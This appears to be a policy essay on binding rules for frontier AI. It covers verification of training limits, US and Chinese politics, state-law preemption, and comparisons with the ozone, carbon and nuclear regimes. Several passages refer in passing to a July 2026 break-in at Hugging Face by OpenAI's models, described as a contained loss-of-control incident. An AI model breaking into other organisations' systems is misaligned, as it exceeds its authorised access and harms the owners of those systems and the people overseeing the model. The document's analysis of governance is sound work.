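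Sceptics answer that governments won't accept inspectors who can read everything, and that the methods that would protect secrets are not yet secure against a state. A government might fake the records by extracting the secret keys from its chips or using lasers to alter their calculations. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in earlier arms control.

AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs, bribed insiders and hacking. That is plausible for research ideas but less convincing for all of a company's code and plans, which a rival would otherwise have to steal piece by piece. The article also compares its inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted each other's warheads. Those inspectors never saw the warheads' designs, whereas inspectors in an AI company would read its research. The AI inspectors might also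 see nothing of a separate military project.

Lower limits on training need better verification. Chip counts and visits would probably expose a violation that needed hundreds of thousands of chips, so they could support a high limit for a few years. That would work only if neither side expected a somewhat smaller secret project to give the other a decisive lead. Governments that did expect this would need the monitors and the neutral data centre first.

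In November 2026 a group of American, Chinese and other researchers described verification methods at different stages of maturity and called for more research, testing and contact with officials and companies before anyone settles on a particular arrangement (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). The American and Chinese governments could start such tests before agreeing on any limit, as the negotiators of the chemical weapons ban did.

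## Who wants binding AI rules and who blocks them

At the end of 2026, no US federal law requires AI companies to disclose, test or limit their most advanced systems, and no treaty limits such systems. Most of the leading companies are American, so the US president and Congress have more power than any other government to block binding rules. From January 2027, opposing parties will control the presidency and Congress.

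### The White House

During 2025 and early 2026, the Trump administration mostly tried to stop others from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

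The administration opposed even mild rules from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with almost 70 percent of the vote.

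Federal officials began to take the dangers of AI more seriously after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the change "remarkable". In September Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord on safety. It provides for internal and external auditors but is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

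Trump's usual argument against binding rules is that they would help China. McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026) reports that he told technology executives in September that the race would have a winner and a loser. A rule that bound China equally would answer that objection, but at a summit in Shenzhen in November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

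Negotiations over those guardrails could test whether Trump's objection is sincere. If he accepts real obligations once China does too, his fear of losing the race was probably real. But he also sees the industry as driving the American stock market, and a deal with China would not reduce what a rule would cost investors. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), told McQue that Trump might still be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day". For the same reason, Trump might not keep a promise to accept binding rules.

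### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said in September that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

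The most specific result was Bessent's statement that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks mentions this. The promise does little to constrain either army, because an officer who has seconds to approve a machine-selected target is still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

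Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is harder to judge whether China would accept the burdens of a rule. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Methods that might protect the weights during checks are still prototypes, so nobody can yet test this claim by offering China a treaty that uses them.

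Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's ministries objected. Bessent said afterwards that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government with this view can share warnings and testing methods because they hardly affect who is ahead, but a limit on capability would affect that. A freeze at present levels would keep China in second place, while a common ceiling would let it catch up, so each government has reason to reject the version that suits the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

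### Europe

The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. But the EU has become less enthusiastic about such rules, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and a wish for faster growth. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

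The EU can set conditions for models that companies offer in Europe, but it has much less influence over a model that an American company keeps for its own use. Britain's government promised AI legislation, then prioritized attracting American investment.

### Congress after the election

In the November midterms Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is still too few to make law without Republican help:

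| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The figures assume that every member votes and that no Democrat defects. A treaty would also need 67 senators.

Some Republicans might help. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But in late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

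Democrats also disagree about what rules they want. Sanders would ban superintelligence outright. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked the candidates for Senate leader to support independent evaluation of AI models and to "consider" a ban on systems that improve themselves. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that Van Hollen, one of the candidates, promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days. On 1 December his colleagues re-elected Chuck Schumer, who has promised an ambitious agenda but has not set that deadline.

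In 2023 Schumer held nine closed forums on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) says that the resulting report emphasised new funding and barely discussed guardrails. Senators had studied AI at length without imposing a burden on anyone. Some incoming House chairs oppose even a special panel to continue the work, because they fear it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

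### The bargain over state laws

The most developed federal bill combines new duties for companies with preemption, meaning federal law would override state law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main requirements as transparency, critical safety incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification. In exchange, the draft would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

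Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote shows that senators would protect the states' right to regulate AI, but not that they would regulate AI themselves.

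In November Trahan proposed that the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not signed on. As with the two carbon tax plans in Washington State, each version gains some supporters and loses others.

Some states have shown more will to regulate AI than Congress has. Illinois passed a bill on frontier safety, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a technology trade group had asked him to veto. But Colorado retreated after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over its 2024 AI Act, replacing the act in May before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

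### What the companies would accept

Leaders of AI companies often describe the dangers more bluntly than politicians do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance of things going "really, really badly". In September 2026 he called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that people should not accept handing society over to AI.

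These statements tell us little about what the companies would give up. A company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again at any time, and its rivals don't have to slow down with it. A binding rule would hold them all to the slower pace, so it should appeal to a company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind its competitors. The September accord contains no such rule, and WPXI says it remains unclear how much government oversight the companies would accept.

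The industry says it objects to state laws because companies can't comply with fifty different sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumed.

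The complaint may still be sincere. At a debate on 1 December, the group's president, Matt Schruers, said he wanted a harmonised national approach and not preemption for its own sake. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested Congress match the strongest protections found in any state. Combining the two proposals would produce a strict national law that replaces all the state laws. If companies fought that too, their main concern was not having to follow many different laws. Companies might react differently to such a law, since the trade group represents many technology firms besides the AI developers.

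### What voters want

More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That figure combines two subjects, and data centres raise fears about electricity bills, water and noise that are unrelated to losing control of AI. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, only about 1 percent named AI. Open questions like Gallup's produce lower figures than direct ones, so comparing the two polls doesn't show how fast concern has grown.

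A town that rejects a data centre loses some tax revenue, but a halt to frontier development might reduce the value of people's pensions and delay new medicines. The exit poll does not show that voters would accept those losses. It does give members of Congress a reason to be seen doing something about AI, which may be enough for a law on incident reporting.

### What followed the break-ins

If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle to binding rules, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models should have helped to remove it. The responses came quickly but required little:

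| Response | Date in 2026 | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | July | Not law; its authors disagree about state laws |
| Bipartisan safety talks in the Senate | September | No law |
| US–China channel for serious incidents | September | Agreed, but not operating by mid-November |
| White House accord | September | Voluntary |
| House caucus on AI safety | November | Over two dozen members, no power to make rules |

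The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, so the break-in did not prompt it. Trahan's November version is stronger, though. According to Lau and colleagues, it would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Draft disclosure laws were available before and after July, and the parties able to block one did not drop their opposition. For this kind of rule, the change test and the availability test both suggest that political will was the obstacle.

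Five months is a short time, however, compared with the more than two years between the first report of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol. The damage in July was also limited, since Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself.

Another shock in 2026 produced binding rules much faster. On 29 October The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had a close relationship with a woman whom American officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the spying accusations groundless. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued its new limits on overseas data centres, and leaders of both parties in the House supported further chip restrictions. The department already had the legal power to act, and much of the burden fell on Chinese customers, whereas a safety law would need a vote in Congress and would burden American companies directly.

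### Is disbelief the bottleneck?

In summer 2026, the head of a think tank that lobbies officials about AI risk argued that the main obstacle was now a lack of political will rather than a lack of research. The argument starts with existing measures that go unused. SaferAI, a group that rates how companies manage risk, gave the best company 35 percent. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59 percent. The US government's AI plan mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, to make it hard to buy the parts of a dangerous virus, but screening is still not compulsory.

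On this account, governments fail to act because most officials have never seriously considered the problem. The lobbyist ranks officials on a scale of belief. The lowest stage is having discussed the problem at all, and the lobbyist estimates that at least a third of the policymakers met at international forums had not reached it. The lobbyist also counts 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. Only about three had reached a markedly higher stage: Senators Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders, who have all introduced bills. The lobbyist says the number of members discussing the subject doubles about every five and a half months, but a rise from "a handful" in early 2023 to 40 by mid-2026 is closer to one doubling a year.

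Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington, proposes hiring more people to talk to officials repeatedly. In 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Green-Lowe would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. This would send money to organisations like Green-Lowe's own, a conflict of interest that Green-Lowe discloses at the start of the essay.

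The ratio doesn't show which kind of work is scarcer. That depends on what one more researcher or advocate would achieve, and a researcher who finds a cheaper way to verify compliance makes binding rules politically easier for every government at once. The emphasis on belief also doesn't fit the people who run AI companies, who have thought about the risk more than almost anyone and keep building. Persuading officials may be necessary, but a fully persuaded official may still fear that a rival will go ahead.

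Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that early rules may lock in the wrong approach. He takes superintelligence seriously but expects a hurried government to write bad law that is hard to repeal. The lobbyist replies that this depends on the odds of disaster, and that if they are about even, waiting is more dangerous. The sulphur dioxide market, with its fixed cap, gives Ball's objection some support. But lawmakers could reduce this risk without waiting by making limits as easy to revise as the ozone treaty's.

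Others expect governments to become alarmed about AI on their own and think verification will then be the main obstacle. The lobbyist answers that basic checks are good enough to begin with. That may be true for a high limit on training, but a stricter limit would need equipment that takes years to develop, and a government that waited until it was frightened could not make up that time. Funding the equipment now would take far less political will than adopting a limit.

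### Waiting for interests to change

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that persuasion will be enough, because the United States and China both want national advantage, smaller powers are betting on AI for growth, and international bodies can't enforce anything. They think a crisis may be the only thing that makes inaction worse for governments than cooperation. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks.

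They also cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning, because governments responded to it separately and badly. They find that crises lead to the best results when institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place, so they want governments to draft treaties in advance and give AI security institutes formal powers to act in an emergency. The July break-in was a small version of the loss of control they describe, and few of these preparations were in place when it happened.

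Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, draws a similar conclusion from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race continued for four years after the First World War, although reasonable people could see it was wasteful. It stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht argues that the United States now has no comparable reason to want an AI treaty, since it can regulate its own companies if it chooses.

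He adds that governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical regulation of a minor subject. When AI became politically important, heads of government reopened compromises their officials had already reached, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects leaders to make narrow agreements at short notice after something has gone wrong, and he recommends having short, separable proposals ready. The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen was about as narrow as he predicted.

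His point about domestic regulation is weaker. Trump's main objection to American rules is that China would not follow them, so an agreement with China might make a domestic law acceptable. The naval treaty also needed no inspectors, so it could work as soon as the governments wanted it. If American and Chinese interests shifted just as suddenly, a strict limit on AI would still have to wait for better verification.

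## Published comparisons of AI with ozone, carbon and nuclear weapons

Most published comparisons between AI and earlier dangers are by people who want a particular kind of rule and stress the features that support it. Checking every comparison against the same six features makes it easier to see what each one leaves out.

| Feature | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
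| Producers | A small group of chemical companies | Nearly everyone | Nine states | A handful of companies, most of them American |
| Substitute | Known molecules, unfinished products | Available for many uses, often at a high upfront cost | Alliances, for some states | Existing and specialised models, for some uses |
| Detectable from outside | Yes, once in the air | Largely, from fuel records | Tests and missile silos, but not stored warheads | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
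| Who gains from restraint | Almost every country, and makers of substitutes | Mostly other countries and later generations | Both rivals, if neither cheats | Disputed |
| Visible harm | The ozone hole | Gradual, and hard to trace to one emitter | Hiroshima, then fallout | Break-ins, so far contained |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Years | Months |

The AI entry for who gains is "disputed" because the answer depends on how dangerous advanced AI turns out to be. If it would endanger its own makers, everyone gains from a limit, but if it mainly brings wealth and military power, the leading country gives up the most.

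### A carbon market for computing power

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph argues that carbon markets worked because regulators found something measurable to limit. He thinks compute is an even better measure, since cloud companies already log and bill for it. In his proposal, a regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training in a given period and issue tradable permits. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier, so a developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same training run. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating, and auction revenue could pay for auditors in poorer countries.

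If a permit normally covers one unit of compute, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 needs 50 permits for a run of 100 units, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150. This rewards safety work, but it also means the cap no longer fixes total compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, 100 permits would cover 200 units, and if the evaluators had been too generous, the amount of dangerous training could double without anyone breaking a rule.

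Trading causes a more serious problem because it can concentrate compute in one company. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so it doesn't matter which factory ends up with the permits. But while ten AI companies that each train on 10 units of compute may produce ten modest systems, one company that buys all the permits can train a single system on 100 units, and that may be the only dangerous one. Permits would tend to go to whoever could profit most from a very large run. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and wants other rules alongside the permits, but the evasion he worries about is developers splitting their training into small pieces. A separate limit on the size of any one run would solve the concentration problem, but most of the safety would then come from that limit rather than from the permits.

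The small number of producers also weakens his case. The American sulphur market had hundreds of participants, while a market with half a dozen large buyers would see few trades, and one buyer could easily corner it. Only the proposal's idea of making unsafe training more expensive survives, and a fee could do that without trading.

The comparison is also historically selective. Australia and the United States had the same measurable unit as the European Union, but Australia repealed its carbon price and the US Senate never passed one. The design problem of finding a good unit was therefore not the main obstacle in either place.

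### Climate policy as a warning

Other writers use climate policy to explain why AI governance is going badly. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* lists three causes: private companies now lead the research, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and the world is bad at collective action, with the climate crisis as the prime example. The second cause resembles the worry about leakage that makes governments cautious about charging steelmakers for carbon. It applies less widely to AI because developers need enormous supplies of chips and electricity, which limits the countries they can move to.

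*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AI is a harder case than climate change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The essay says most shared problems become easier with time, because the damage grows until cooperation is visibly worthwhile. It argues that AGI is different because it offers an exceptional prize to whoever stops cooperating, and the damage may come too late for anyone to learn from it.

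The essay is too generous to climate policy. Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge after decades of increasingly visible warming, so visible damage doesn't reliably produce political will. AI has also caused some visible harm. The break-in at Hugging Face was widely reported, but the rules that followed were mostly voluntary. The essay's argument about speed is stronger. Governments that need twenty years of bad experience before they act could still limit much of the warming, but they might not have that long with AI.

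*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who works on climate, warns against assuming that China will always obstruct an agreement. Many climate campaigners assumed this after China refused binding targets and contributed to the failure of the Copenhagen summit. China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. The example is a good reason not to treat a refusal as permanent. But China's position changed as it built an industry that profits from cutting emissions, and no industry of comparable size yet profits from limiting AI.

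In a forum discussion of Josephine Schwab's essay *What AI governance can learn from climate*, a reader who works on climate accepted many of the parallels but found little in them to act on. The reader took them mainly as evidence that fast-moving problems are hard to handle wisely. Schwab replied that campaigners could use the political contacts that climate groups and others have spent decades building. She also suggested two measures drawn from the ozone treaty, binding capability thresholds and penalties for staying outside an agreement.

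### Ozone as a precedent for a halt

Schwab argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators, and she would like benchmarks of AI capability to serve the same purpose. The treaty limited the tonnage of particular gases that each country made and used. The nearest equivalent in AI is the number of chips or the amount of compute, while a capability score is closer to the safe level of ozone, which negotiators avoided arguing about. The precedent therefore supports a threshold based on chips or compute rather than the capability threshold she proposes. She acknowledges that benchmarks are hard to set while AI systems change so quickly.

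Her suggestion about penalties has better support, because the threat of a trade ban seems to have brought countries into the ozone treaty. Members of an AI agreement could withhold chips or access to their markets. This would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Washington's threats over the shipping charge also suggest it would retaliate.

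Calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are common, but a detailed plan for a "Montreal Protocol for AI" is hard to find, and the treaty usually appears as a supporting example. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for a worldwide moratorium. They propose giving one international institution the sole right to train advanced AI. Everyone else would have to train with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's present threshold for systemic risk, though specialised systems could still flourish. The institution would look for AI that is safe by design, starting at the level of existing models.

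This plan includes a search for a substitute, which many proposals for a halt lack. But hundreds of firms looked for CFC replacements, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues would concentrate the work in one place, so the ozone case supports their ban much better than their monopoly. They admit that concentrating the work could slow safety research and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

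Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, draws a more limited conclusion from the Montreal Protocol. He cites it and several arms treaties to show that a ban on large AI training would have precedents, but adds that none of them shows it would be easy. He notes that the CFC market was worth around $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $4 trillion. The first figure is the size of a product's market and the second is a company's share value, and his own rough guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times as large as the CFC market. An industry of that size can resist a ban much more strongly, but this doesn't weaken his conclusion, because he claims only that governments have done similar things before.

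Scher also points out that a nuclear weapon strengthens its owner, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would destroy its owner too. A government that believed this would have reason to hold back even if its rivals did not. The United States arguably had a similar reason to cut CFCs even if other countries did not. The governments that matter most in AI lack that belief, since they still regard a lead over their rivals as protection.

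### Nuclear safeguards

Researchers most often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons, many of which discuss the IAEA as a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their compute limit partly on nuclear non-proliferation, but say they do not assume that political will exists.

The comparison is strongest for physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, a frontier model needs specialised chips, and only a few plants can make either. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and a finished model can be leaked and copied, unlike plutonium. Hatz takes both points from Sastry and colleagues, who still favour controlling chips. Copying is a serious problem for plans to restrict advanced AI to a few countries. It matters less for a limit on all new training,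 because a forbidden model could be copied only after someone had broken the limit.

A difference in strategic value is a more serious problem for the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe, in an extract in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, observe that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. They see no such plateau for AI. A government with enough warheads can accept a limit on them, but one that expects every improvement in AI to bring a further advantage will be reluctant to accept any limit. Boudreaux, whom Hatz cites, argues that the superpowers agreed to the non-proliferation treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. The IAEA's inspections support a bargain that the strongest states already wanted, and an "IAEA for AI" would have no such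 bargain to support. Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar balance could arise if each power were able to sabotage the others' AI projects, though testing this would require extensive sabotage or fear of it.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering and finds no perfect analogue. Vermeer's advice depends on how AI develops. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can control, nuclear governance is a useful model. If the risks are minimal, private standard-setting like that used for the Internet may be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he suggests genetic engineering as a model, because scientists in that field paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety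 rules.

He cites encryption as a warning. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software until around 2000. Determined users got it anyway, American firms lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023.

This conditional approach is sensible, but an AI capability can move from one of Vermeer's scenarios to another as training becomes more efficient. Rules modelled on nuclear safeguards would then work for a while before facing the difficulties of controlling software.

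Speed also affects how a treaty should end, but the precedents offer little help with this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties including the Montreal Protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention and START, and found none that sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Few people want CFCs or anthrax bombs back, so the lack of such conditions has done little harm. Limiting AI means giving up benefits that people want, and governments may refuse to join a treaty that doesn't set out how the limits could end.

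Finke recommends a limit for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a member could respond before an outsider caught up. The figure will need revising if construction gets faster.

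### Objections to arguing from precedent

The main precedents cover only about half a dozen of the 64 (2⁶) combinations that the six features would allow even if each could take only two values. Almost any difference between ozone and carbon can therefore look like the reason one treaty succeeded, and nobody can rerun history with one feature changed to check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes violations of the Biological Weapons Convention to its lack of formal verification. That is plausible, but Western teams that visited Soviet germ laboratories in 1991 left without proof of violations.

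Authors also tend to choose famous cases. Vermeer openly selected his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. That is a good reason to examine them, but cases chosen this way can't show how often such governance works. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Maas and Villalobos for a framework convention on AI, a general treaty whose details follow later in protocols. This approach looks successful if judged by the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, but governments also used it for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

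Hindsight also distorts how a case is described. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes Montreal's success to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and economic arrangements that addressed unequal burdens. But when governments signed the treaty in 1987, the cause of the ozone hole was unproven, and the main replacement refrigerant and the fund for poorer countries were still to come. Some of these supposed preconditions were partly results of the treaty. Waiting for AI to meet them all would hold it to a higher standard than ozone met in 1987.

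President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but according to Vermeer, only ten have ever had them. An observer in 1963 could reasonably have called the spread of the bomb unstoppable, because the better-known facts supported that view.

The best reply to these objections is that a case can show how someone removed an obstacle without predicting whether anyone will do so again. One example is enough to prove that something is possible. With the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, inspectors could check one fact about a sealed object and learn almost nothing else, which is what designers of AI verification are trying to achieve. Hatz similarly argues that much of the nuclear literature supplies concepts, warnings or bold options that governments once took seriously, and that none of these uses requires AI to closely resemble a bomb. Finding that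 a nuclear rule would fail for AI is also useful.

Paul Scharre, in another extract in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, argues that complete bans have generally lasted better than complicated limits on use, and quotes Thomas Schelling's explanation that "no gas" is a clearer rule than "some gas". A compute threshold is a "some gas" rule, because nothing obvious separates 10²⁵ operations from twice as many. The missile treaties also set arbitrary limits, but these held for years because each side could count the other's launchers. A compute limit would likewise depend on counting chips.
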